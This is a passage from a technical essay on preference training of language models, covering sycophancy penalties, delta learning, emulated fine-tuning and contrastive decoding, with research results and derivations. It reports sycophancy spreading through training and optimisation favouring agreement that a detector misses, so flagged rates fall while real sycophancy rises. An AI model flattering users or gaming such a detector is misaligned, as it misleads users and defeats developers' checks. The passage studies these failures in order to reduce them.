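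If the reward for agreement is the problem, a developer could subtract it. Shapira and colleagues look for the smallest correction that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. Among all models that agree with the false claim no more often than the before model did, they find the one closest to the ordinary after model. It is the model that training would produce if every agreeing answer lost a fixed amount of reward,

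λ(x) = max(0, β · log(m1/m0))

In the example, m1/m0 is e^5 and β is 0.1, so the penalty is 0.5, equal to the unwanted bonus, and agreement stays at 30% instead of rising to 98%. Since the penalty is the same for all agreeing answers, it doesn't change their relative probabilities, and training can still favour the clearer ones. However, the penalty doesn't reduce the original 30%, which is a serious limitation if most sycophancy comes from earlier stages of training.

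Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so the paper also derives a single penalty that keeps average agreement from rising. Agreement can still rise sharply on some prompts and fall sharply on others. Suppose agreement earns a bonus of 1 on half the prompts and nothing on the other half, and the before model agrees 30% of the time on both. With β = 0.1, a single penalty of about 0.87 keeps the average at 30%, but agreement doubles to 60% on the biased prompts and almost disappears on the others.

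Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite a similar one that Papadatos and Freedman (2024) tested with best-of-N in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. Papadatos and Freedman trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to recognise sycophancy from a reward model's internal activity, and subtracted its score from the reward. They asked a language model for feedback on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. As N increased towards 32, the feedback depended more on the user's opinion with the ordinary reward and less with the corrected one.

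Any such penalty needs a reliable detector of agreement. The version by Shapira and colleagues also requires knowing that the user's claim is false, since otherwise it would penalise a model for agreeing with something true. Agreement is hard to detect when an answer merely accepts the user's framing or leaves out an objection, and optimisation will favour the forms of agreement that the detector misses.

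Suppose the penalty is the correct 0.5, but the detector misses one agreeing answer in twenty. These missed answers start as 1.5% of all answers and keep their full bonus. With β = 0.1, optimisation raises their share to 69% and total agreement from 30% to 78%. The share of answers that the detector flags falls from 28.5% to 9%, so a developer who relied on the detector would think the penalty had worked.

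Training can also exploit a corrected reward in other ways. *Pressure, What Pressure?* describes training Llama 3.1 8B with a reward that scores several aspects of an answer separately, so that giving in to pressure and following evidence earn different amounts. Without a minimum length, the model learned to write very short answers, such as a single hedging sentence. These all earned the same low reward, which left no differences in reward to learn from.

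The best evidence that penalising sycophancy can work at scale comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic responses became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. The two models differ in many other ways, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to this reward. OpenAI does not say whether the same grader supplied both the reward and the test scores. If it did, the test scores would not reflect any sycophancy the grader missed during training.

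## Learning from the gap between two weak teachers

Optimisation enlarges any consistent difference between chosen and rejected answers. This is harmful when the difference is a bias, but optimisation should also enlarge a small advantage in quality. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a language model can therefore learn from two teachers that are both worse than itself.

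Suppose a student model solves 80% of a set of maths problems, and two smaller teacher models solve 67% and 60%. Training the student to imitate either teacher would probably make it worse. Geng and colleagues instead pair the teachers' answers, mark the better teacher's answer as chosen and the other as rejected, and train the student on these preferences. Mistakes that both teachers make cancel in the comparison, so the training does little to teach them to the student. The student learns mainly from what the better teacher does differently, and it may be able to go further in that direction than either teacher.

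The *delta learning hypothesis* is that, for some such pairs, imitating the chosen answers hurts the student or at best does nothing, but training the student to prefer them to the rejected answers improves it beyond the quality of the chosen answers. "Delta" refers to the difference in quality between the two answers in a pair.

### The same answers, imitated or preferred

Geng and colleagues took UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers by many language models, and removed all answers from models rated near or above Llama 3.2 3B in public votes. They then trained two Llama models on the remaining answers, either by imitating the chosen answer in each pair or by applying DPO to the pairs. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks.

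| Student | Before training | After imitation | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

Imitating weak answers lowered the larger student's score by 7.8 points, while preference training raised it by only 0.6, so the harm from imitation is much clearer here than the benefit of preference training.

The gains were larger for Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a model that had been trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. The standard recipe for its preference training, Tülu 3, uses strong models to write the answers and GPT-4o to judge them, and the judging costs about $10,000. Geng and colleagues used no judge. They took all the chosen answers from one small model and all the rejected ones from the next smaller model in the same family. The scores below are averages over eleven benchmarks.

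| Preference data | Chosen teacher's score | Rejected teacher's score | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 34.3 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 38.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 45.8 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3 data, from strong models | – | – | 63.0 |

The best pair matched the strongly supervised data, but its chosen teacher, Qwen 2.5 3B, scored 63.1 on the MATH benchmark, twice the student's 31.2. Some of the improvement may therefore be ordinary learning from a better teacher. The pair of 1.5B and 0.5B models is a stricter test because its chosen teacher was weaker than the student on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The teacher scored 66.2, and the student still improved from 76.0 to 79.8.

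Model size is a crude guide to which answer is better. GPT-4o preferred the larger model's answer in 80.5% of the pairs, yet relabelling the best data with GPT-4o's verdicts gave the student a score of 62.9, similar to its score with the size-based labels. The recipe also worked on another student, OLMo 2 7B, whose score rose from 50.0 to 55.0, while training on its own strongly supervised data gave 54.8.

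In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a model that reasons at length before answering. Training their 8B student to imitate a 7B model's solutions made it worse at maths. But training it to prefer those solutions to a 3B model's helped about as much as training it to prefer correct to incorrect solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1.

### Reversed and equal pairs

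Preference training might improve a model for reasons unrelated to the gap. To test this, Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 prompts to prefer its own answers to those of Llama 3.2 3B. The preferred answers could not be better than the student's, because the student had written them. This training raised the student's average score from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the labels lowered it to 63.2, and training the student to imitate its own answers lowered it to 62.7. The direction of the preference evidently matters, though these differences are small.

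A test by Lee and colleagues fits less well. They had a 4B model write solutions to maths problems and trained the 8B student on four kinds of pair. The student's maths score rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, depending on the kind of pair. Training it to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones worked best, but the reverse also helped. The researchers conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning, not the final answer. However, if correct solutions are also better reasoned on average, preferring the incorrect ones should have lowered the score. Some of the gain may therefore come from preference training in general.

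### From three headings to eighty-one

In the most dramatic result, Geng and colleagues measured an answer's quality by its number of bold section headings, which a program can count. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on answers with two or three headings, fewer than it normally wrote.

| Training | Average number of headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate answers with 3 | 4.4 |
| Imitate answers with 2 | 2.9 |
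| Prefer 3 to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 to 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one answer with 3 to another with 3 | 6.1 |

After learning to prefer three headings to two, the model turned nearly every word into a heading. None of the training pairs showed that 81 headings are worse than six. Pairs with equal numbers of headings had almost no effect, so the growth came from the one-heading difference.

A rough calculation shows that this takes little fitting. Suppose the number of headings follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, and training multiplies an answer's probability by a fixed factor for each heading in it. The average number of headings then grows by the same factor, so going from 5.9 to 81.1 requires a factor of 13.7. This raises the log-odds of an answer with three headings over one with two by log 13.7, or 2.6. If β is 0.1, the implicit reward gap is only 0.26, and the DPO loss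 has fallen from 0.69 to 0.57. Further training would still increase the number of headings. To stop the growth, a developer would need to end training early or add pairs in which the answer with too many headings loses.

### A theorem about two teachers

Geng and colleagues prove that delta learning can work in a much simpler setting, logistic regression. A model here is a list of d weights, and each input is a list of d random numbers. The model multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results and answers 1 if the total is positive or 0 if it is negative. A perfect model of the same kind supplies the correct answers. Any other model's accuracy depends only on α, the cosine of the angle between its weights and the perfect ones:

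accuracy = 1 − arccos(α) / π

Suppose the student has α0 = 0.8, the better teacher αc = 0.5 and the worse teacher αr = 0.3. Their accuracies are about 80%, 67% and 60%, as in the example at the start of this section.

Training increases the log-probability of the better teacher's answer minus that of the worse teacher's answer. When the teachers agree, even on a wrong answer, the two terms cancel and the student learns nothing from that input. When they disagree, the student's weights change to favor the better teacher's answer. Averaged over all inputs, the student's weights move in the direction of the better teacher's weight vector minus the worse teacher's, with both vectors scaled to length 1 before subtracting.

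To see whether this helps, we can split the student's weights into a component in the perfect model's direction and an error at right angles to it. If the weights also have length 1, these components are 0.8 and 0.6. The difference between the teachers has a component of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 in the perfect model's direction and a component s in the direction of the student's error. The student's ratio of error to truth starts at 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. A small step along the teachers' difference lowers this ratio only if s/0.2 is less than 0.75, so s must be below 0.15.

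In general, the student improves if

(αc − αr)(1 − α0²) > α0 · √(1 − α0²) · s

The left side is the useful signal, here 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072. The right side, here 0.48 · s, measures how much the difference between the teachers' errors aligns with the student's error. The left side depends on the teachers' accuracies only through their difference, so both teachers can be worse than the student.

**Random errors usually do no harm.** In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so s tends to be small if the teachers' errors point in random directions. In the example, the standard deviation of s is about 1.29/√(d − 1), and s exceeds 0.15 for 36% of teacher pairs when d is 11, for 12% when d is 101, and for about 0.01% when d is 1,001. Geng and colleagues give a more cautious guarantee that, with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher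 pairs with 70% and 60% accuracy will improve a student with 80% accuracy.

But the improvement may be tiny, because errors unrelated to the student's still build up as training continues. If the teachers' errors are random and d is large, the student's accuracy in the example can rise only from 79.5% to 79.6%. About twice as much training as it takes to reach that peak brings accuracy back to 79.5%, and unlimited training would lower it to 55%. The student gains more if the teachers' errors are similar, because more of the error cancels, and this is a good reason to take both teachers from the same family. If the cosine between the two error directions is 0.9, the best possible accuracy is 80.4%.

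Teachers from the student's own model family learn from similar data, so they probably share some of its errors. An error that both teachers share with the student to the same degree cancels. But suppose the better teacher's weights contain 0.5 of the student's error and the worse teacher's only 0.3. Then s is 0.2, which is above the limit of 0.15, and the student gets worse even though it is learning to prefer the more accurate teacher. If the worse teacher has more of the student's error, s is negative and training helps more than usual.

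Shared errors can even be necessary. When the student's own answers are the chosen ones, as in the Llama experiment, moving towards them does not change the direction of its weights, so it can improve only by moving away from the weaker model. In the example, this helps if the weaker model's ratio of the student's error to truth is above 0.75, so with αr = 0.3 it must contain more than 0.225 of the student's error. A model with unrelated errors would not meet this condition, but a smaller model from the same family might well do so.

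We have no comparable way to measure a language model's errors as a single direction. The theorem therefore helps explain how delta learning can work, but a developer cannot use it to choose teachers in advance.

### How wide the gap should be

Geng and colleagues studied the effect of the gap's size by pairing seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5B to 72B, in all 21 combinations. GPT-4o scored samples of each model's answers from 1 to 5. The student, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, improved more as the average gap between its teachers' scores widened to about 0.55 points, after which the gains levelled off.

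Training on two of the pairs, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, left the student worse than before. During training, it became less likely to give either the chosen or the rejected answers. DPO allows this because its loss depends only on the gap between their likelihoods. Geng and colleagues suspect that this drop in likelihood is particularly harmful when both answers are much better than the student's own, because the student then learns to avoid good answers.

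The quality of the chosen answers also seems to matter, but gains stopped growing noticeably once the chosen teacher was about as good as the student. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) gives this quality more weight, arguing that it limits what DPO can achieve and that a wide gap helps mainly by encouraging better chosen answers. The 21 pairs cannot fully separate the two explanations, because a better chosen teacher also widens the gap. The pair of 1.5B and 0.5B models gave a smaller gain than its gap predicted, which suggests that a poor chosen teacher does reduce the gain. But the pair still improved a student already well ahead of both teachers, so the quality of the chosen answers cannot be a strict limit.

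In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 students of 7B to 72B to write code, varying only the rejected answers. The chosen answers were always correct solutions by GPT-4o. The rejected answers were failed solutions, either from a model of the student's own size or from a smaller one. In all 18 combinations of student and smaller model, the smaller model's failures worked better. For example, the 14B student's success rate was 63.3% with failures from a 1B Llama model, compared with 59.7% with failures from a model of its own size.

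All the rejected solutions failed at least one test, so a simple count of right and wrong answers would show the same gap in every case. The researchers suggest that a strong student's failures are often near misses. Pushing the student away from them also pushes it away from much that is correct. In their simplified model of DPO, the net benefit of a source of rejected answers, compared with some alternative source, is

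a · (1 − 2c)

where a is the total amount by which it moves the student towards or away from better performance, and c is the share of that movement in the wrong direction. If c is 0.3, only 40% of the movement is left as a net benefit. If c is above 0.5, the source does harm. The benefit in this model grows in proportion to the amount of training, while the possible error grows with its square, so a good pair of teachers is again no protection against training for too long.

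A wider gap may also help on some tasks and not others. When Lee and colleagues kept a 3B model as the rejected teacher and made the chosen teacher progressively stronger, the student's scores rose steadily in science and coding but hardly changed in maths, even though all the training problems were mathematical. The researchers think the student may already have been too good at maths to gain much more.

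### Delta learning in OLMo 3

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a large-scale use of the method. For its reasoning models, the team took chosen answers from Qwen3 32B and rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B. A 7B development model had an average score of 70.3 before this training. Training it to imitate the chosen answers lowered the score to 64.5, while training it instead to prefer them to the rejected ones raised the score from 70.3 to 72.9.

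This is good evidence that a model can learn from a contrast when it no longer learns from imitation, but the chosen teacher, Qwen3 32B, was not weak. It averaged 83.2 on the same benchmarks, well above the student. The improvement was also uneven, as the student gained 7.5 points on a recent mathematics competition but lost 4.5 on a test of following precise instructions.

The team also found that the gap between chosen and rejected answers can disappear by accident. For the models that answer without long reasoning, it tried to improve an older preference dataset by having stronger models write the answers and a newer GPT model judge them. The new data worked no better than the old (an average of 55.4 against 55.5), probably because even the rejected answers were now good. Adding answers from weak models raised the score to 56.3, and always rejecting the worst answer raised it to 57.4.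 Delta learning pairs alone gave 57.6, and combining them with the GPT-judged pairs gave 60.4.

Scores on a chat benchmark and a logic benchmark peaked at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on a mathematics benchmark kept rising for longer. The team therefore treated the number of pairs as a setting to tune.

### Everything else that differs between the teachers

A developer who always prefers the larger model's answers rewards everything that distinguishes them from the smaller model's, not only their quality. We can work out the reward exactly. Suppose model C writes every chosen answer and model R every rejected one. If we see two answers, A and B, without their labels, the log-odds that A is the chosen one are

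log(C(A|x) / R(A|x)) − log(C(B|x) / R(B|x))

The Bradley–Terry reward of an answer y is therefore log(C(y|x) / R(y|x)), up to a constant for the prompt. Putting this into the penalised solution shows that after(y|x) is proportional to

before(y|x) · (C(y|x) / R(y|x))^(1/β)

With β = 0.1, training raises the ratio of the teachers' probabilities to the tenth power. Suppose C uses bullet points in 30% of its answers, R in 20% and the student in 10%, and the teachers differ in nothing else. At the optimum, the student would use bullet points in 16% of its answers with β = 1 and in 96% with β = 0.1. Developers usually stop training well short of this optimum, but the training they do still pushes the student toward it.

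Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show how easily style can give away the label. If a feature appears in a share p of the chosen model's answers and a share q of the rejected model's, someone who sees only that feature can pick the chosen answer with probability

1/2 + |p − q| / 2

For shares of 90% and 40%, this is 75%. Collecting more pairs from the same two models does not reduce this figure. Qwen3 4B wrote a longer answer than Qwen3 0.6B in 82% of pairs. In a data set drawn from many models, the chosen answer was longer in only 55% of pairs. Two OLMo 2 models wrote answers of similar length, but a simple classifier could still tell them apart fairly well by their formatting.

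The researchers also found that delta learning worked much less well than Geng and colleagues had reported. Training OLMo 2 1B on data from many models, labelled by a language-model judge, raised its average score by 4.8 points. Training it on answers from a single pair of models lowered the score by 0.1 points on average across several pairs. Other students showed a similar disadvantage. We do not know exactly why the two studies disagree, but the choice of teachers may be part of the reason. In Geng and colleagues' best data, the chosen answers were slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones, so training on them did not reward longer answers.

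Curci and colleagues did not remove the stylistic differences directly, so they have not shown that style caused the poor results. They found that using nine models instead of two, still without a judge, improved the average for three of four students. For Gemma 2 2B, the gain grew from 0.8 to 2.0 points. With more models, the chosen answers no longer all share one model's habits. *Olmo 3* dealt with length more directly, keeping only pairs in its chat data whose answers differed by at most 100 tokens.

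**Safety can fall while other scores rise.** Qwen 2.5 3B is better than Qwen 2.5 1.5B on most benchmarks but easier to trick into answering harmful requests. When Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT to prefer the 3B model's answers to the 1.5B model's, its average score for resisting such tricks fell from 90.1 to 74.7. The 3B model's weaker resistance probably explains only part of the drop. Llama 3.2 3B resists these tricks better than Llama 3.2 1B, yet training the student to prefer its answers still lowered the score to 82.0. Geng and colleagues suspect that the prompts are part of the cause, since training on Tülu 3's own data also lowered the score, to 79.1.

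**Sycophancy can spread through ordinary answers.** Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often a model gives up a correct answer to a factual question when the user objects. Qwen3 32B did so 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. In OLMo 3 7B, preference training raised the rate from 12% to 32%. Training only on the delta learning pairs raised it to 35%, while training on the same pairs with the labels reversed lowered it to 0.6%.

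The researchers then trained 15 students with different teachers from three model families. The log ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Imitating the chosen answers had less than half the effect of preference training, so most of the sycophancy came from the contrast between the teachers.

Few of the training pairs showed a model giving in to a user. A language-model judge found agreement with the user in 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair accepted a user's false claim, it was the chosen answer 10.6% of the time. That share corresponds to log-odds of about −2.1, so by the mixed-pair statistic of Shapira and colleagues, training on these pairs should make a model less sycophantic. But their theory treats the probability of each answer as separate. In a real network, learning to write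 more like Qwen3 32B on ordinary prompts can also change what the model does when a user objects.

This makes the problem hard to fix by cleaning the data. Blank and colleagues looked for the pairs most responsible, using a method that had worked for another unwanted behaviour, but removing as many as 60,000 of them did not reduce sycophancy. Changing the teachers is more promising. Data with answers from many models and a GPT judge raised the sycophancy rate less than half as much as the full OLMo 3 data did. On the Tülu 3 prompts, the original data from many models slightly lowered sycophancy, while new answers from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B more than doubled it. Blank and colleagues recommend choosing teachers with similar levels of sycophancy, so that this trait cancels and the difference in quality remains, although a developer can do this only for traits that someone has thought to measure.

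## Contrasting a model before and after alignment

Two teachers of different sizes differ in knowledge, style and sycophancy. Comparing one model immediately before and after an alignment step gives a much narrower contrast, consisting mostly of the changes that step made. Researchers have added these changes to larger models, exaggerated them while a model writes, and trained other models on the exaggerated text. The results are often good, but these methods carry over the step's unintended changes as well as the intended ones.

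### What each contrast keeps

For a given prompt, let *truth* stand for the log-probabilities that a perfectly informed but unaligned model would give to every possible answer. A real model then has the log-probabilities

before = truth + s

after = before + a + e

where s is the pretraining error, a is the change the developers intended and e is the alignment-step error. Each term is a list with one number per answer. Adding the same number to a whole list has no effect, because the probabilities must still sum to 1. The table gives the coefficient of each term in four uses of these models.

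| What the developer uses | truth | s | a | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The after model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The pure difference, after − before | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The difference added back with gain g, before + g · (after − before) | 1 | 1 | g | g |
| A weak model's difference added to a strong base model | 1 | 1 (the strong model's s) | 1 (the weak model's a) | 1 (the weak model's e) |

The coefficients of a and e are equal in every row. Any weighted sum u · before + v · after contains v times a and v times e, so no choice of u and v lets a developer keep the intended change and drop the error. Separating them requires information from outside the two models, for instance from people who read the new model's answers.

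The same argument applies to truth and s, which both have the coefficient u + v. The pure difference removes the pretraining error only by removing the model's knowledge as well. It can rank answers, but a developer has to add it to a base model to generate good ones, and the base model has its own pretraining error.

### Three replies to one question

Suppose a model can give three replies to a question, one correct, one wrong and one that merely flatters the user. A gain of 2 multiplies each reply's probability before alignment by the square of the after/before ratio, then rescales the results to sum to 1. For the correct reply, the product is 0.25 × 1.2² = 0.36, which becomes 0.24 after rescaling.

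| Reply | Before | After (gain 1) | After/before | Gain 2 | Gain 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Wrong | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Flattering | 0.10 | 0.30 | 3.00 | 0.60 | 0.82 |

Ordinary alignment helped here by making the correct reply more likely and the wrong one much less likely. A gain of 2 further reduces the probability of the wrong reply, but flattery gains more probability than the wrong reply loses, leaving the correct reply slightly less likely than before alignment. The correct reply's ratio is 1.2, well below the 3.0 for flattery. In this case the correct reply is most likely at a gain of almost exactly 1, so exaggerating the effect of alignment makes it less likely.

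Now suppose the third reply is an honest "I'm not sure", and the developers wanted the model to say so more often. The probabilities are the same, but gain 2 now looks like a success. The two models' outputs alone don't distinguish these cases.

### Which model counts as "before"

Whether a fault belongs to s or to e depends on which two training stages the developer compares. Yang and colleagues measured how often models gave up a correct answer for a wrong one under pressure. For SmolLM3, the rate was 24.5% after mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, and 53.4% after supervised fine-tuning. The original base model's rate was higher still. Subtracting the mid-trained model from the fine-tuned one therefore gives a difference that pushes towards sycophancy, but the difference pushes away from it if the base model is subtracted instead. If the developer subtracts the fine-tuned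 model from the final one, most of the remaining sycophancy is a shared error and cancels.

The high score of the base model may partly reflect how readily base models change any answer. In a more careful breakdown, Yao and colleagues find that base models already give more weight to claims from some sources than others, in roughly the same order as post-trained models, but that post-training produces the tendency to abandon an answer when a user objects in conversation. Contrasting a base model with its chat version would therefore mostly cancel the source preferences and retain the tendency to give in to objections.

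Overconfidence is another sizeable error introduced by the alignment step. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested several models on 22,267 factual queries. The base models gave confident wrong answers to at most 0.5% of them, and alignment multiplied these errors. In Llama 3.1 8B, alignment raised the expected calibration error, which measures the typical gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, from 0.018 to 0.262. The difference between the base and aligned models therefore includes this loss of calibration along with the changes the developers intended.

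### Adding a small model's change to a large one

Aligning a large model is expensive, so a developer may prefer to align a small one and transfer the change. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, call this *emulated fine-tuning*. With the Llama 2 family, for example, they compute

Llama 2 70B base + (Llama 2 7B chat − Llama 2 7B base)

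in log-probabilities, one token at a time. In one of their illustrations, a user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small chat model replies with a place, as it should, but does not know the right city. The large base model knows the city but may continue with a year. The small pair's difference favours places over years, and when added to the large model it yields the correct city.

This works because, as the table shows, the small model's ignorance is in both its versions, so it cancels, and the large model's knowledge takes its place. Averaged over three model families and two sets of prompts, the combination achieved nearly 70% of the improvement in factual accuracy that comes from using the large fine-tuned model instead of the small one. Mitchell and colleagues also tried the reverse, adding a large model's change to a small base, which improved helpfulness more than accuracy.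 GPT-4 judged both qualities, so these results include any biases it has.

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, tested the same formula on standard benchmarks.

| Benchmark | 7B chat | 70B base | 70B base plus 7B difference | 70B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (win rate) | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| School maths problems | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
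| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| TruthfulQA, written answers both true and informative | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

Liu and colleagues report that the method closes an average of 88% of the gap between the base and chat versions of the 70B model. It closes 97% of the gap in following instructions but only 53% in maths, where the small model apparently had less to pass on.

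On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the combination's written answers were true 92.3% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the 70B chat model. Liu and colleagues suggest that direct tuning damages some of a model's knowledge. In the terms of the coefficient table, the combination replaces the strong model's alignment-step error with the weak model's, which seems to have been smaller on this test.

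The method did less well on programming. With the difference from a 7B Python specialist added, the 70B base model scored 50.6 on a set of data science problems. The small specialist alone scored 53.6, and a directly tuned 70B model scored 67.6. The paper suggests that a larger general model may add little once the small one has specialised.

The difference between two small models can be added to a large model from another family. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) added the difference between two versions of OLMo 2 1B to Llama 3.1 8B, and the combination consistently outperformed both the base Llama and the small tuned model. However, *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) points out that such formulas recover the intended large model exactly only if its difference from the starting model is linear in the small pair's difference.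 *Cross-model Control* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives some reason to expect the differences to match roughly. It fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B on the same data and found that their log-probabilities shifted in very similar ways.

### Corrections that the large model does not need

So far we have treated s as an error that alignment leaves alone. Alignment often repairs part of it, for example by teaching a model not to repeat itself. If the step removes a share h of the pretraining error, then −h · s is part of the intended change, and the difference added back with gain g contains

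(1 − g · h) · s

If alignment removed half the error, a gain of 2 removes all of it. This is the only case in which exaggerating a contrast reduces a pretraining error. A gain of 3 would leave an error half the original size in the opposite direction.

The danger is greater when the difference goes to another model. The remaining error is then

strong model's s − h · weak model's s

which is small only if both models had the error to begin with. Suppose a small model says "yes" too readily, so that its log-odds of "yes" are too high by 2, and alignment lowers them by 1.5. A strong base model without this fault correctly gives "yes" a probability of 73% on some question. Adding the small model's difference reduces this to 38%, and the strong model now favours the wrong answer.

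Wu and colleagues report a result that fits this pattern. They fine-tuned a model with only 110 million parameters to follow instructions and added its before-and-after difference to three sizes of Llama 2. The scores are win rates against an older OpenAI model on 805 instructions.

| Llama 2 base model | Alone | With the 110M pair's difference | With a 110M corrector trained on a 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
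| 7B | 4.2 | 8.5 | 30.4 |
| 13B | 5.3 | 10.5 | 39.0 |
| 70B | 11.6 | 8.6 | 49.8 |

The difference helped the smaller models and hurt the largest one, though the drop at 70B is only about two standard errors, so chance could account for some of it. The last column shows Wu and colleagues' method, which trains a 110M model to correct the output of a frozen Llama 2 7B and then reuses it on the other models. Both add-ons use 110M models, so size does not explain why the corrector did so much better at 70B. A more likely reason is that the small pair's difference reflects what a 110M model needed to learn, while the corrector learned what a 7B model needed, which is much closer to what a 70B model needs.

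### Contrastive decoding

Errors that one model has more strongly than another are also the basis of *contrastive decoding*, which Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, introduced for models of different sizes. Large models sometimes repeat themselves or drift off topic, and small models do so more. The method therefore looks for text with a high value of

log(large model's probability) − log(small model's probability)

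In one example, the large model's most likely next words are "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", which have already appeared. The large model assigns the correct continuation, "1961", a probability of only 0.1, but the small model assigns it a much lower probability, so "1961" scores highest when the two models are compared.

Used alone, the difference fails in two ways. It can score absurd tokens above sensible ones. In the same passage, the large model gives "NetMessage" a probability of about three in a billion, but the small model's probability is tens of thousands of times lower, so "NetMessage" has a higher contrast than any sensible word. The difference also gives low scores to correct tokens that both models predict confidently. After "unic", both models give the ending of "unicorn" a probability near 0.99, so the contrast is almost zero. This is the zero in the truth column of the coefficient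 table.

Li and colleagues deal with both failures by considering only tokens that are at least a tenth as probable as the large model's most likely token. "NetMessage" falls far below this cutoff. When the ending of "unicorn" has a probability of 0.99, no other token can reach 0.099, so that ending is the only candidate left. Human evaluators judged the resulting text more coherent than ordinary sampled text 2.6 times as often as the reverse. However, the cutoff does not guard against plausible errors. In the three-reply example, the after model's most likely reply has a probability of 0.40, so the cutoff is 0.04, and the flattering reply is well above it at 0.30.

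The weaker model must also make the *same* mistakes. Li and colleagues found that very crude models, which predict a word from counts of short word sequences, made the text worse because they had too many errors of their own. Tao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *EpiCoDe*, worked out the algebra for two stages of training the same model. Let the after model's error have standard deviation σ and the before model's error kσ, with correlation ρ between them. With gain g, the variance of the combined error is

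σ² · [g² + (g − 1)²k² − 2g(g − 1)kρ]

The following table gives its standard deviation at gain 2, as a multiple of σ. A value below 1 means the contrast reduced the error.

| Before model's error | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same size as after model's | 2.24 | 1.73 | 1.18 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 times as large | 2.50 | 1.80 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Twice as large | 2.83 | 2.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |

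With a before model whose errors are 1.5 times as large, contrast helps only if the correlation exceeds 0.875. Tao and colleagues' results suggest that real cases are often close to the break-even point. When they applied contrastive decoding to a fine-tuned DeepSeek 7B model, its average score rose from 49.8 to 50.2, with gains in law and logic and a small loss in maths. (They did somewhat better by also applying a gain to the model's weights.)

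*How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (2026) found that contrastive decoding corrected false statements that there was no audio, as well as open guesses, but mostly failed to correct faulty reasoning and confident wrong answers. The paper attributes the difference to the opening words of hesitant answers. The weaker model gives these words high probability, so subtracting its scores makes them less likely.

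Contrast can also strengthen a mistake that the later model introduced. *LoopCD* (2026), which contrasts late and early stages of models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly, acknowledges this risk. To measure it, the researchers found words that one such model had settled on late in its computation and replaced them with the words it had favoured earlier. This repaired some answers to maths problems but spoiled correct ones more often. The later stage was therefore better on average, which is enough for the method to raise a benchmark score, but a developer worried about flattery needs to know about the cases where the earlier stage was right.

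### Training on exaggerated alignment

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* uses contrastive decoding on a before-and-after pair to write training data for a larger model. The method, ConG, has four steps.

1. The small model, such as Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, writes five answers to each prompt. A reward model picks the best and the worst, and DPO on these pairs produces the after model.
2. Contrastive decoding between the small model's two versions writes one new answer to each prompt.
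3. A larger model, such as Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, learns to imitate these answers.
4. The larger model then writes its own answers, and DPO trains it to prefer the contrasted ones.

In step 2, each candidate token gets the score

(1 − α) · log(after/before) + α · log(after)

The coefficient α runs backwards from what one might expect. At α = 1 the contrast disappears and the formula is ordinary decoding from the after model, while at α = 0 only the contrast is left. Rearranging the score gives

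α · [log(before) + (1/α) · log(after/before)]

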